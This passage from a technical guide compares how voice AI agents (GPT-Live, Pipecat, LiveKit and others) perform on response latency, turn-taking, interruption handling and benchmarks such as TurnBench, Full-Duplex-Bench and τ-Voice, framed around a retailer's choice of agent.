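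Responses from the same call share a connection and a server, so they are not independent. If one call has a bad connection, all eight of its answers may be late, and treating them as eight separate pieces of evidence makes the result look too certain. Popoca Moran and colleagues therefore resampled whole calls, a form of bootstrapping:

1. Draw 77 calls at random for each agent from its own 77, allowing the same call to appear more than once.
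2. Calculate the median of all the responses in the drawn calls, and the difference between the agents.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences as the ends of the 95% confidence interval.

The Pipecat and LiveKit calls were drawn in matching pairs, because the two agents had alternated during one night and each pair used the same scenario. GPT-Live ran on another day, so its calls could not be paired this way.

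### How 0.8 and 2.4 seconds can both be right

OpenAI describes its published figure only as how quickly the agent starts its reply after the user finishes a turn. It does not say where on the audio path it measured either moment. Popoca Moran and colleagues divided each wait into four consecutive segments, using GPT-Live's timestamps and the times at which the service's messages reached their computer.

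| Segment of the wait | Median |
|---|---|
| From the end of speech until the service returns the text of the caller's last word | 1,082 ms |
| From the end of that word to the start of the answer, by GPT-Live's timestamps | 800 ms |
| Remaining time until the answer reaches the computer | 297 ms |
| From the computer to the listener's ear, including buffering | 171 ms |

The second segment, the 800 ms between the end of the question and the start of the answer in the session's audio, closely matches OpenAI's 0.798 seconds. These timestamps leave out the time the audio takes to pass through the network and OpenAI's service in each direction. That time, the first and third segments together, had a median of 1,367 ms. It varied little, with the middle half of responses between 1,284 and 1,464 ms, and was nearly the same with and without tools.

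To check this, the researchers opened separate sessions with one-line instructions and no tools. By its own timestamps, GPT-Live now answered almost as soon as the line ended, but its first audio still took 1.2 to 1.3 seconds to arrive. The delay not covered by the timestamps was 1,394 ms over WebSocket and 1,368 ms over WebRTC, so the choice of connection made little difference in these 24 trials. The network explains little of this delay, because the round trip to open a connection to OpenAI's entry server took only about 42 ms. Popoca Moran and colleagues could not tell whether the rest was spent receiving the audio, transcribing it, waiting for computing capacity or encoding the voice.

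The separate sessions also help to explain Agora's figure. Agora measured 1.1 seconds from the last sound of the question to the first audible sound on the phone, which is close to the wait in these simple sessions. GPT-Live took longer to start answering in the negotiation calls, which had longer instructions and needed tools. The ChatGPT app and the developer service may also run on different infrastructure, so the agreement is only rough.

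The match between 800 and 798 ms is also weak evidence. OpenAI's figure comes from Full-Duplex-Bench, which uses different recordings and, if OpenAI kept the standard scoring, counts early answers as zero. The 800 ms median covers answers with and without tools, and the median without tools was 600 ms. All the reported values for this segment are multiples of 200 ms, which suggests that the timestamps advance in 200 ms steps. The evidence supports the claim that OpenAI's figure leaves out a large part of the wait, but it does not show exactly how OpenAI measured that figure.

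### Whether GPT-Live was faster than Pipecat

GPT-Live had the lowest overall median in the freight study, but its lead over Pipecat depended on how the researchers summarised the responses. A positive number in the table means GPT-Live was faster.

| Summary | GPT-Live's median lead | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 171 ms | −3 to 323 ms |
| Same mix of scenarios for both | 171 ms | 52 to 296 ms |
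| Equal weight for each line | −19 ms | −172 to 127 ms |
| Timed until the tool result, where speech came first | 83 ms | −157 to 279 ms |
| First sound of any kind | 471 ms | 348 to 559 ms |
| Responses without a tool | −338 ms | Not reported |

The second row repeats the comparison while keeping the number of calls from each scenario fixed. The estimate is the same, but the interval is narrower and excludes zero. The third row uses only the 38 lines that all three agents heard, and gives the average across those lines of the difference between the agents' medians. Pipecat was faster on 23 of the 38 lines.

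These summaries differ because the agents did not hear the same mixture of lines. The harness sometimes chose a different line depending on what the agent said, and some agents ended the call sooner than others. GPT-Live also did best in the two scenarios where the caller mentioned no amounts of money, while Pipecat did best in the other three. A summary of all responses gives more weight to lines that came up often. That weighting would suit the retailer if its calls had the same mixture, but a freight negotiation is a poor guide to how often customers will ask where their parcel is.

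Weighting each line equally gives a fairer comparison of how fast the agents handle the same request. The interval for that comparison lies entirely within the retailer's 300 ms margin, so this result is no reason to choose either agent for the speed of its content. The advantage in first sound is larger than the margin, even at the lower end of its interval. It would matter if the retailer found that callers were giving up during silences, although a short filler could bring Pipecat some of the same benefit.

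The retailer should choose its main summary measure before running the test. Otherwise, someone who preferred GPT-Live could report the time to first sound, someone who preferred Pipecat could report the wait for responses without tools, and both would be quoting the data accurately.

### How far the results apply

All the lines came from one speaker using a good microphone. Other accents, background noise or a hesitant caller could change how long each end-of-turn detector waits. The tests also used one computer on Wi-Fi, and the audio never passed through a telephone network. The differences caused by server location, especially LiveKit's, could therefore be larger or smaller elsewhere.

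The researchers tested GPT-Live 18 days after the two cascades because OpenAI had withdrawn the early version they tested first. Any change in the network or the providers' services during that time is part of the measured difference, and resampling the calls cannot remove it. Alternating all three agents in one session, as the researchers did with Pipecat and LiveKit, would have spread such changes evenly across them.

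The agents also used different conversational models. GPT-4.1 mini, which ran both cascades, took about 0.7 seconds to produce its first words, twice the 350 ms in the Pipecat maintainers' example. A model that fast would make Pipecat's answers roughly 0.3 seconds faster without any change to the framework, a gain larger than GPT-Live's lead across all responses. The study therefore can't show whether a full-duplex model is inherently faster or slower than a cascade, only how these three agents compare.

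## Scoring turn ends, pauses and interruptions

A service can answer faster by cutting callers off, and delay figures alone would not show this. The retailer therefore has to score when each agent speaks, waits and stops, as well as how long it takes to answer.

### Four cases and three measures

A test of turn-taking scores four cases.

| Case | Example | Right response | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
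| Turn end | "Where's my parcel?" | Answer | Staying silent, or answering late |
| Pause | "My order number is four, seven..." | Wait | Cutting in |
| Barge-in | "No, the other address" | Stop and listen | Talking on |
| Backchannel | "Mm-hm" | Keep talking | Stopping |

For turn ends, recall is the share that the system answers, and the false-positive rate is the share of pauses in which it speaks. For interruptions, recall is the share of barge-ins that it yields to, and the false-positive rate is the share of backchannels at which it stops. If a test contains 200 turn ends and 100 pauses, a system that answers 180 of the turn ends and speaks during 10 of the pauses has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a system that responds to every silence has perfect recall and one that never speaks has no false positives.

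Signed delay is the time of the system's decision minus the time of the event, so it is negative if the system decides before the turn ends. Testers usually report the median, which covers only the events the system detected. A system can therefore have a short median delay if it responds quickly to a few obvious turn ends and misses the rest.

### Why answering sooner means cutting in more often

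A detector that relies only on the length of a silence can interrupt fewer pauses only by answering later. In the conversations that Eskimez and colleagues recorded for TurnBench, the median pause within a turn was 0.51 seconds, while the median silence between speakers, when they did not overlap, was 0.38 seconds. A detector set to 0.5 seconds would interrupt about half of the pauses within turns.

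Suppose ten callers pause for 250, 300, 350, 400, 450, 550, 650, 800, 1,000 and 1,500 ms while reading out an order number.

| Silence required | Minimum delay after a finished turn | Pauses cut into |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 200 ms | 10 of 10 |
| 500 ms | 500 ms | 5 of 10 |
| 900 ms | 900 ms | 2 of 10 |
| 1,600 ms | 1,600 ms | 0 of 10 |

The only setting that never interrupts these callers already exceeds the retailer's 1.5-second target before the agent has started to compose an answer.

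A trained detector can do better, but it still needs a confidence threshold, and lowering that threshold brings faster answers and more false starts. The setting a detector runs at is called its operating point. If detector A has both higher recall and a higher false-positive rate than detector B, A may be no better than B and just set to respond more readily. To find out, a tester can run both at several operating points and compare their recall at the same false-positive rate.

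In the freight study, Pipecat's voice activity detector waited for 0.2 seconds of silence by default, and LiveKit's waited for 0.55 seconds. Popoca Moran and colleagues counted 513 cuts in the middle of a caller's line for Pipecat and 43 for LiveKit, over 77 calls each. The silence setting may not explain the whole difference, because the two frameworks also use different trained end-of-turn detectors.

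The 513 cuts also overstate how often Pipecat interrupted callers. Pipecat joined the pieces before it answered, and its voice overlapped the caller's only once in 77 calls. A tester who counted cuts in the framework's log would have concluded that Pipecat interrupted almost every line, so cuts and audible interruptions need separate counts.

### TurnBench: fourteen detectors on the same conversations

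Eskimez and colleagues published TurnBench in August 2026 to compare detectors under one set of rules. They hired 106 voice actors and recorded 30 hours of English conversation between pairs of them, in six styles from casual talk to storytelling. Each actor sat in a separate booth, so the two voices are on separate tracks.

The benchmark keeps an event only if at least two of the three annotators gave it the same label and placed its start and end within 200 ms of each other. Of the annotators' labels, 85.8% met this standard. The scorer ignores stretches without a majority label. It also ignores failed attempts to interrupt, since they sound the same as successful ones at the start.

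Each system outputs the times at which it detects a turn end or the start of an interruption. A detection counts as correct if it falls between 0.25 seconds before the labelled event and 3 seconds after it. False positives are measured on pauses for turn ends, and on backchannels and noises for interruptions. Eskimez and colleagues chose each system's operating point on a separate set of conversations and scored it once on the test set. They rank systems by recall but disqualify any with a false-positive rate above 0.15, so a system cannot rank first by responding to everything.

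| System | Turn ends: recall | False-positive rate | Median delay | Interruptions: recall | False-positive rate | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness detector | 0.718 | 0.632 | −117 ms | 0.996 | 0.445 | 123 ms |
| OpenAI Realtime, server VAD | 0.955 | 0.525 | 282 ms | 0.990 | 0.458 | 184 ms |
| OpenAI Realtime, semantic VAD | 0.303 | 0.018 | 793 ms | 0.484 | 0.271 | 196 ms |
| Kyutai Semantic VAD | 0.773 | 0.059 | 1,007 ms | 0.898 | 0.081 | 559 ms |
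| Smart Turn v3 | 0.752 | 0.047 | 1,017 ms | 0.107 | 0.093 | 159 ms |
| Voice Activity Projection | 0.845 | 0.055 | 368 ms | 0.945 | 0.107 | 994 ms |
| Mimi Endpointer | 0.782 | 0.078 | 645 ms | 0.899 | 0.106 | 1,007 ms |
| ESPnet Turntaking | 0.826 | 0.078 | 862 ms | 0.573 | 0.080 | 210 ms |
| ESPnet Turntaking Perchannel | 0.711 | 0.081 | 730 ms | 0.611 | 0.135 | 859 ms |
| WavLM Base Causal | 0.403 | 0.061 | 701 ms | 0.820 | 0.111 | 580 ms |
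| WavLM Large Causal | 0.408 | 0.054 | 683 ms | 0.637 | 0.094 | 832 ms |
| WavLM Large Anchor | 0.800 | 0.054 | 1,076 ms | 0.868 | 0.054 | 1,412 ms |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 0.657 | 0.022 | 1,234 ms | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |
| Moshi | 0.233 | 0.044 | 702 ms | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |

The two OpenAI rows come from the same interface. Its silence-based detector, server VAD, caught 95.5% of turn ends but also responded in 52.5% of pauses. Its word-based detector, semantic VAD, responded in 1.8% of pauses but caught only 30.3% of turn ends. In a call with ten turn ends and five pauses, an agent using server VAD would respond to nine or ten of the turn ends and cut in during two or three of the pauses. With semantic VAD, it would respond to three turn ends within 3 seconds and cut in during a pause about once every eleven calls. A score for "OpenAI Realtime" is therefore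 almost meaningless without the setting.

The word-based setting may be less bad than its recall suggests. It can wait up to 8 seconds, while TurnBench counts a turn end as missed after 3, so some of the misses may be very late answers. An answer after 4 seconds would still annoy a caller, but it is better than no answer. The median delay of 793 ms does not show whether this happened, since it covers only the 30% of turn ends that the detector caught in time.

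The best overall system in August was Voice Activity Projection, a model trained on recorded conversations to predict who will speak next. It had the highest recall under the cap for both turn ends and interruptions, but it took almost a second to recognise an interruption. The systems that recognised interruptions within about 200 ms either stopped for too many backchannels and noises or missed a large share of interruptions.

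A false-positive rate of 0.107 for interruptions also leads to many mistakes, because backchannels and noises are much more common than interruptions. The whole collection contains 1,151 agreed interruptions and 17,511 backchannels and noises. If Voice Activity Projection's rates held throughout, it would catch about 1,090 interruptions and stop wrongly about 1,870 times, so nearly two-thirds of its stops would be mistakes. A similar false-positive rate does much less harm for turn ends, because the collection contains 8,197 turn ends and only 4,254 pauses.

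People set a stricter standard for responding at turn ends than for stopping when interrupted. When these actors changed turns smoothly, the next speaker started a median of 151 ms before the other had finished. After an interruption began, however, the interrupted actor kept talking for a median of 1.48 seconds. The actor may have spent part of that time finishing a sentence rather than noticing the interruption. Still, a caller used to talking with people may tolerate an agent that takes a second to stop.

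Results for turn ends have improved quickly. By 27 November 2026, Eskimez and colleagues had ranked 15 entries from outside developers, and 13 of them had a higher recall than Voice Activity Projection. One entry, OpenYap Turn, had a recall of 0.978, a false-positive rate of 0.077 and a median delay of 298 ms. The group's August conclusion that no system was fast, selective and reliable at once no longer holds for turn ends. The delays cover only the decision, so a caller would also wait for transport and the answer.

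The recordings are clean and all in English. Eskimez and colleagues also note that the interruption test plays a system the speech of two people, so it does not suit models that listen while they generate their own speech. This is why Gemini and Moshi have no interruption scores. The task-oriented conversations are the closest to a customer-service call. They contained 5.0 backchannels a minute, almost as many as the 5.2 in casual talk, where systems made the most false interruptions. Callers may murmur less to a machine than the actors did to each other, but the retailer should not assume that service calls are an easy case.

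### Full-Duplex-Bench: testing a system that talks back

Lin, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Duplex-Bench*, play recorded or synthetic speech to a complete conversational system and examine what it says in return. The first version has four kinds of test:

- For pauses, the system hears 216 recorded and 137 synthetic turns with a hesitation in the middle. The recorded pauses last between 0.4 and 1.0 seconds.
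- For turn ends, it hears 119 recorded turns, followed by 5 seconds of silence in which to answer.
- For backchannels, it hears 55 recordings of someone holding the floor, and should offer an occasional "mm-hm" without taking over.
- For interruptions, it hears 200 synthetic dialogues in which the user asks something and then speaks again about 7 seconds later.

The main score is the takeover rate, the share of trials in which the system says anything more than a backchannel. It should be low for pauses and backchannels, and high for turn ends and interruptions. Latency is an average over the trials in which the system takes over.

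| System | Takeovers in recorded pauses | Takeovers at turn ends | Average latency at turn ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 98.0% | 94.1% | 0.27 s |
| Freeze-Omni | 48.1% | 33.6% | 0.95 s |
| Gemini Live (2.0 Flash) | 31.0% | 65.5% | 1.30 s |

Moshi had by far the lowest latency, but it took over slightly more often in pauses than at turn ends, so its speed reflects a tendency to talk at any time. Gemini Live distinguished pauses from turn ends to some degree, but it failed to answer a third of the finished turns. OpenAI's published figure of 0.798 seconds for GPT-Live comes from this test and should be read alongside the model's pause score.

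*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025), the second version, tests what happens when someone speaks over the system. The test program asks a question, waits about 4 seconds so that the system is in the middle of its answer, and plays one of four sounds: an interruption, a backchannel, the user talking to another person, or a stranger talking in the background. Stop latency is the time from the start of the overlapping speech until the system falls silent. Response latency is the time from the end of the overlapping speech until the system next speaks. A language model reads the transcript and judges whether the system answered the new speech, carried on with its original answer, or did something else.

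| System | Answered an interruption | Answered a backchannel | Answered talk to someone else | Answered background speech | Average stop latency for interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 78% | 3% | 91% | 93% | 0.23 s |
| Freeze-Omni | 72% | 7% | 58% | 63% | 1.42 s |
| Moshi | 50% | 2% | 20% | 21% | 1.16 s |
| Gemini Live (2.0 Flash) | 33% | 1% | 0% | 70% | 2.20 s |
| Amazon Nova Sonic | 24% | 0% | 10% | 1% | 2.25 s |

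GPT-4o Realtime was the fastest to stop speaking and the most likely to answer an interruption. It was also the most likely to answer people who were not talking to it, and it stopped speaking after about 0.2 seconds in all four situations. Nova Sonic ignored almost all background speech, but also most interruptions. A caller with a television on would do better with Nova Sonic, except when trying to correct it. All five systems are now old versions, but the pattern is a reason to ask for the false-alarm tests whenever a company advertises how quickly its agent stops.

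### What the automatic scores leave out

Full-Duplex-Bench uses simple rules that a program can apply. It counts a system's speech as a backchannel if the speech lasts less than a second and contains fewer than two words, so "Oh, right" counts as taking over and a quick "No" counts as a backchannel. Lin, Lian and colleagues say that a better detector was beyond the scope of their work, and that their scores do not yet show which behaviour people prefer.

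The scores can also depend heavily on settings unrelated to turn-taking. JSALT's *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.0 model outputs*, published by a team at a speech-research workshop in 2026, includes two runs of NVIDIA's full-duplex model PersonaPlex that differ only in the recorded voice it imitates. The model took over in 23% of the synthetic pauses with one voice and 64% with the other. Average latency at turn ends fell from 0.40 seconds with the first voice to 0.02 with the second, partly because the scoring counts early starts as zero latency. With 137 pauses, chance alone would move a rate of 23% by about 7 percentage points either way, so the voice clearly mattered, and two companies could correctly report very different scores for the same model.

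JSALT also tested a retrained version of the model that never took over during the synthetic pauses but answered only 24% of finished turns.

Backchannels, such as "mm-hm", are also hard to score. The first version of Full-Duplex-Bench counts a system's backchannels and compares their timing with that of human listeners, but a well-timed one may still be misleading. *DuplexAct* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a backchannel fits the situation, for example by signalling agreement or uncertainty, and whether the system's later answer is consistent with it. An agent that murmurs "right" while a customer explains a refund and then says it did not understand would fail.

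Another approach replaces fixed rules with a model trained on human conversation. Arora and colleagues' model predicts, every 40 ms, whether a person would be about to take the turn, make a backchannel or interrupt. They used it to assess Moshi and a cascade in conversations with 11 people. Unlike totals of silence and overlap, the model's predictions can show whether an overlap came at a plausible moment. However, the model was trained on Switchboard, a collection of American telephone calls from the early 1990s, and the 11 participants were mostly the researchers themselves and their colleagues.

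### Putting a price on both kinds of mistake

*Semantic-Aware Interruption Detection in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Xia, Mu and colleagues, 2026) presents SID-Bench, which converts every mistake into seconds so that a buyer can compare a slow, careful system with a fast, jumpy one on a single score. The benchmark contains 3,200 clips of recorded Chinese and English conversation and 500 clips of noise or near-silence. Many of the clips start as a backchannel and turn into an interruption, as in "Mm, no, make that Saturday". For these clips, timing starts at the first word that carries a new intention, "no" in this case, which is fairer than starting at the first sound.

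The average penalty time has four parts:

- If the system stops after a real interruption, the penalty is the time it took to stop.
- If it stops when it should have kept talking, the penalty is the whole planned length of its turn.
- If it talks through a real interruption, the penalty is the length of the speech that the user did not want.
- If it rightly keeps talking, there is no penalty.

If an agent has a 10-second answer to give, stopping 0.4 seconds after a real interruption carries a 0.4-second penalty, while stopping for an "mm-hm" carries a 10-second penalty. A basic voice activity detector reacted instantly but stopped wrongly in 84% of cases, for an average penalty of 3.6 seconds. Moshi stopped wrongly in only 12% of cases but took 2.5 seconds to yield, for an average of 3.2 seconds. Xia and colleagues trained their own detector to recognise intent, and its average penalty was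 0.7 seconds.

The ranking depends on the penalty for a false stop. Penalizing the whole turn makes sense if the agent permanently loses its place. But in the freight calls, Pipecat and LiveKit spoke again after every false stop, typically 2 to 3 seconds later. Counting only that silence would reduce the oversensitive detector's penalty. The retailer could use the same method with its own penalties, provided it chose them before seeing the results. These false-stop rates are not comparable with TurnBench's, because Xia and colleagues divide by all the test cases, including the real interruptions.

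### Control trials: does the agent stop because of the caller?

An agent that falls silent after an "mm-hm" may have been about to pause anyway. Popoca Moran and colleagues controlled for this in a separate set of 15 calls to each freight agent. Whenever the agent had been speaking for a second without a break, the test harness played an interruption such as "Listen, does that include the tolls?", a backchannel such as "ajá", or nothing. The silent trials served as controls for how often the agent stops when nobody has spoken. An agent counted as having stopped if it fell silent for at least 0.7 seconds, starting within 3 seconds of the event.

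| | Pipecat | LiveKit | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped for an interruption | 26 of 27 | 22 of 22 | 25 of 26 |
| Median time to stop | 344 ms | 878 ms | 1,242 ms |
| Stopped for a backchannel | 26 of 28 | 21 of 22 | 20 of 29 |
| Median pause after stopping for a backchannel | 2,149 ms | 3,331 ms | 1,241 ms |
| Stopped in a silent control | 0 of 28 | 0 of 22 | 13 of 29 |

All three agents yielded to almost every interruption. Pipecat and LiveKit also stopped for nearly every backchannel but never stopped in the controls, so the backchannels must have caused the stops.

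GPT-Live's results are harder to interpret because it often pauses for about a second in the middle of an answer. It stopped for 69% of the backchannels, but also in 45% of the controls. The backchannels therefore raised the rate by an estimated 24 percentage points, but with so few trials the researchers could not rule out that they had no effect (p = 0.13). The pauses were also about as long with a backchannel as without one (1,241 against 1,308 ms). Without the controls, a tester would have counted all 20 stops as backchannels mistaken for interruptions.

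The controls also indicate that some of GPT-Live's 25 stops for interruptions were probably pauses it would have made anyway, so its median time to stop mixes reactions to interruptions with unrelated pauses. The second version of Full-Duplex-Bench doesn't correct stop latency for such pauses, so a model that pauses often could appear to yield quickly.

SID-Bench's near-silent clips raise the same problem. Moshi stopped speaking in 168 of the 300, and Xia and colleagues conclude that it reacts to faint breathing and microphone hiss, but it may instead have paused or finished what it was saying. A run with no input at all would help tell these explanations apart.

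Even after 0 stops in 28 controls, the true stop rate could be as high as about 10%. Comparing two services takes many more trials. If one cuts into 5% of pauses and the other into 10%, the retailer needs roughly 430 pauses per service to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming that the trials are independent. Using recorded callers makes that many trials practical. On a live connection, the tester also has to allow for network delay, which changes when each sound reaches the agent.

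### What the agent does after it stops

Stopping for a backchannel such as "mm-hm" is a minor annoyance if the agent then picks up where it left off. GPT-Live continued its sentence in 10 of the 19 cases in which it stopped for a backchannel and spoke again, Pipecat in 5 of 26 and LiveKit in 5 of 21. Pipecat most often treated the sound as the caller's answer (10 cases).

This can be expensive in a negotiation. In one Pipecat call, the caller had asked for 18,000 pesos, and the agent began, "Carlos, I can raise the offer to sixteen...". The caller said "Ok" over it, and the agent stopped, registered an agreement at 16,500 pesos and hung up. The caller had heard only the start of the offer, but the language model took "Ok" as a yes because the conversation history contained the agent's whole message, which ended by asking whether they had a deal.

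An "ok" or similar sound spoken over the agent led it to register an agreement in 3 of Pipecat's 15 calls, 2 of LiveKit's and none of GPT-Live's. Including other causes, such as fragments of a caller's line, 5 of Pipecat's 12 registered agreements lacked the caller's acceptance, as did 7 of LiveKit's 13 and 1 of GPT-Live's 10. The counts are small, the researchers did not test them statistically, and only one researcher classified what the agents said after stopping. Even so, a single case is enough to show that the fault exists, and a latency test would not have detected it.

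Both frameworks have settings that might help, but the study did not try them. One makes the agent ignore speech shorter than a set number of words, but the agent would then also talk over a plain "no". Popoca Moran and colleagues recommend having the program code check that the caller heard the full amount and accepted it with more than a backchannel. A retailer would want a similar check before an agent cancels an order.

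An agent can also stop correctly and then give the wrong answer. The first version of Full-Duplex-Bench asks a language model to rate the answer after an interruption from 0 to 5, and Moshi, which took the turn every time and after only 0.26 seconds, averaged 0.8. SID-Bench does not examine the answer at all. Modi, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *EchoChain*, concentrate on it. Their test interrupts the assistant with new information at a fixed time after it starts to speak, and human reviewers write specific criteria for a correct answer to each conversation. They distinguish three ways of failing:

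- The assistant acknowledges the new information but does not use it. For example, it accepts that the user avoids caffeine and still recommends a drink that contains it.
- The assistant forgets something agreed earlier, such as giving every time in two time zones.
- The assistant deals only with the interruption and drops the original request.

An answer passes only if it meets every criterion. Across 200 conversations, xAI's Grok Voice Agent passed 48.5%, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime 45.0%, Amazon's Nova Sonic 2 26.5% and Gemini Live 2.5 16.5%. The test does not include GPT-Live, which was released to developers later. The pass rates probably understate how these systems do in ordinary calls, because reviewers saw only conversations in which an automatic check had flagged a failure.

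As a control, Modi and colleagues also took 48 of the conversations and gave the assistants the same information after the answer had finished instead of during it. Failures fell from 92 to 55. Interrupting therefore made the assistants noticeably worse, but most of the failures remained when the user waited, so better interruption handling alone would not prevent them.

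## Comparing models without a live clock

A test on a live service measures the network and the provider's servers along with the model. That suits the retailer, but someone comparing models needs to exclude the network and servers. Offline testing does this by giving the model a finished recording and scoring its finished answer, however long the answer takes. Simulated time keeps a two-way conversation going but advances it in fixed steps of audio, so real time can pass between steps without moving the conversation forward.

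### Big Bench Audio: one recording, one complete answer

Big Bench Audio contains 1,000 spoken questions, 250 in each of four categories. Artificial Analysis took the questions from Big Bench Hard, a written reasoning test, and used 23 synthetic voices to speak them, according to its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*.

| Category | Shortened example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Formal fallacies | Every friend of Glenna is a friend of Tamara. Everyone outside two groups is a friend of Glenna. So is everyone outside those groups a friend of Tamara? | Valid |
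| Navigate | Take 10 steps, turn around, take 4 steps, then 6. Are you back at the start? | Yes |
| Object counting | Count the fruit in a list of nine kinds, some of them more than one. | 14 |
| Web of lies | Leda tells the truth, Alexis says Leda lies, Sal says Alexis lies, and so on. Does the last speaker tell the truth? | Yes |

The model receives each question as an audio file and answers aloud. A second model then compares the answer with the official one. Three of the categories have only two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 37.5%, plus any counting questions guessed correctly. Scores also cluster near the top of the scale. Eleven Realtime Max scored 98.8%, which leaves almost no room for the test to show that another system reasons better.

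Some testers transcribe a model's spoken answers and grade the text. *MiMo-Audio* (2025), for example, used the speech recogniser Whisper to transcribe answers and GPT-4o mini to grade them. If the recogniser transcribes a correct "fourteen" as "forty", the speech model loses the point.

### Audio MultiChallenge: the same conversation for every model

Longer conversations are harder to test with recordings. Suppose a recorded customer says, "Yes, the second one." The line makes sense if the model has just offered two delivery slots, but not if it has offered one or asked for an order number. Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025), in *Audio MultiChallenge*, call this conversation drift, which is why they don't play recorded turns one by one. Their objection would apply to any test in which each model produces its own half of the conversation, whether through a real-time service or another interface.

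A test from the data company Scale AI gives every model the same conversation history, with the user's turns as audio and the assistant's as text, and scores only the reply to the last turn. It has 452 English conversations of three to eight turns. The 47 speakers had no script and hesitated, rambled and corrected themselves, as in "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six." The conversations test whether a model remembers earlier details, keeps following instructions, stays consistent and applies corrections. Human writers set 1,712 yes-or-no criteria, and a reply passes only if it meets every criterion for its conversation.

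Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with thinking on, passed 54.65%. GPT-Realtime passed 23.45% with text replies and 20.35% with spoken replies. Other models that could reply both ways also tended to score slightly lower in speech, so text-reply scores probably overstate how well a model would do on a call. Even for spoken replies, the grader reads the text the model produces alongside its audio, so a model could garble an order number aloud and still pass if the text was right. Gosai and colleagues list this as a key limitation.

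The speakers talked to GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro until the model made a mistake, and the test keeps only conversations that ended that way, so the pass rates don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. This selection probably lowers the scores of those two models in particular, though Gemini 2.5 Pro still came second with 46.90%.

Offline testing is well suited to comparing a native speech model with a cascade, because neither the network nor an end-of-turn detector affects the result. Gosai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the original audio and, separately, transcripts from a recogniser. On 385 conversations where the words carried the meaning, it passed 55.58% with audio and 49.87% with transcripts. On the other 67, which included background sounds, tone of voice or interruptions by other people, it passed 49.25% with audio and 34.33% with transcripts. The model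 is the same each time, so hearing the audio probably accounts for most of the difference. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in thinking mode, did better with transcripts (45.71%) than with audio (41.56%) on the 385 conversations.

### What an untimed score leaves out

Offline tests don't limit how long a model takes to respond. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 40.04% of Audio MultiChallenge with thinking on and 26.11% with it off, but neither score reflects the extra wait. Developers can adjust GPT-Realtime-2's reasoning effort, and raising it from minimal to high increased the model's Big Bench Audio score from 71.8% to 96.6% and the time it took to produce audio from 1.12 to 2.33 seconds, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. The extra 1.2 seconds would use up most of the retailer's 1.5-second target.

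Published scores often come from the slower settings. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* reports GPT-Realtime-2's gains over GPT-Realtime-1.5 at high effort for Big Bench Audio and at extra-high effort for Audio MultiChallenge, but the default effort is low. A developer who kept the default would get a faster but probably less accurate agent than the one tested.

Offline tests also cannot show whether a system talks at the wrong moment. The recording is complete before the model starts, so a system that would have cut in after "My order number is four, seven..." can still get full marks. No one speaks over the model's answer either, so the tests don't measure how it handles being interrupted.

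A tester can run part of a conversation live while keeping the history fixed. In the simplest of the three test modes in OpenAI's evaluation guide for GPT-Live, the tester supplies the earlier turns as text and plays only the latest request as audio. Every trial then starts from the same point, but the network and servers again affect the result because the last turn runs on a live service.

### How τ-Voice runs a call in simulated time

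*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests whole customer-service calls in which both sides can talk at once. Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, developed the benchmark with a researcher at Princeton. It has 278 tasks: 114 in retail, 114 in telecoms and 50 for an airline. The agent has to find records, follow a written policy and change a database. It passes if the database ends in the expected state and, where the task requires it, the agent has told the caller the right things. Sierra had already used the same tasks to test text agents, so the voice results can be compared with text results.

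The test program divides a call into ticks of 200 ms. In each tick, the caller and the agent exchange exactly 200 ms of audio, which may be speech, noise or silence:

1. The program sends the service the next 200 ms of the caller's side.
2. It collects whatever speech the service has produced and adds it to a buffer.
3. It plays the first 200 ms of the buffer to the simulated caller and keeps the rest.
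4. The caller's software decides whether to go on listening, answer, murmur "mm-hm" or interrupt.
5. If the caller interrupts and the service stops, the program empties the buffer.

Suppose the service sends 700 ms of speech in one tick. The caller hears 200 ms, and 500 ms stays in the buffer. In the next tick, another 300 ms arrives, the caller hears 200 ms, and 600 ms remains. If an interruption then cuts off the answer, the program discards the remaining 600 ms. The program also releases the agent's transcript in step with the audio. When 2 seconds of a 10-second answer have played, the caller's software has received only the first fifth of the text, so it cannot react to words the agent hasn't said yet.

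GPT-4.1 writes the caller's lines and ElevenLabs' software speaks them. The caller normally answers after the agent has been silent for a second. Every 2 seconds while the agent talks, one language model checks whether the caller should interrupt, and another checks whether the caller should give a backchannel.

The simulated caller needs computing time, which the agent would register as silence on a live call. Ray and colleagues avoid this because, they report, the real-time services from OpenAI, Google and xAI count audio time instead of wall-clock time. A detector set to wait for 500 ms of silence counts only silent audio, so if the program pauses for a second between two ticks and sends no audio, the detector counts no silence. The caller can therefore use a large, slow model and still appear to answer promptly. The caller's software took up to about 1.5 seconds at the 95th percentile.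 Ray and colleagues also tried deliberate delays of 5 seconds and saw no adverse effect on the agents.

### What the latency figures include

Simulated time keeps the caller's delays out of the measured latency, but not the provider's. τ-Voice's appendix defines the agent's audio for each tick as what the service streams during the tick's "wall-clock duration". If the service is still computing, it sends nothing, the caller hears a silent tick, and the measured latency grows. Network delay and a busy server have the same effect. The latency figures therefore reflect the network and the provider's servers as well as the model.

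They also depend on how fast the program runs the ticks. Let *D* be the silence the detector waits for, which the service counts in audio, and *W* the time for computing and the network, which passes in the real world. If *r* real seconds pass for every second of simulated audio, the measured latency is *D* + *W*/*r*. With a *D* of 500 ms and a *W* of 600 ms, and ignoring rounding to whole ticks, the same service would give these results:

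| Pace of the test | *r* | Measured latency |
|---|---|---|
| Half speed | 2 | 800 ms |
| Real time | 1 | 1,100 ms |
| Double speed | 0.5 | 1,700 ms |
| Clock stopped until the answer is ready | No fixed value | 500 ms |

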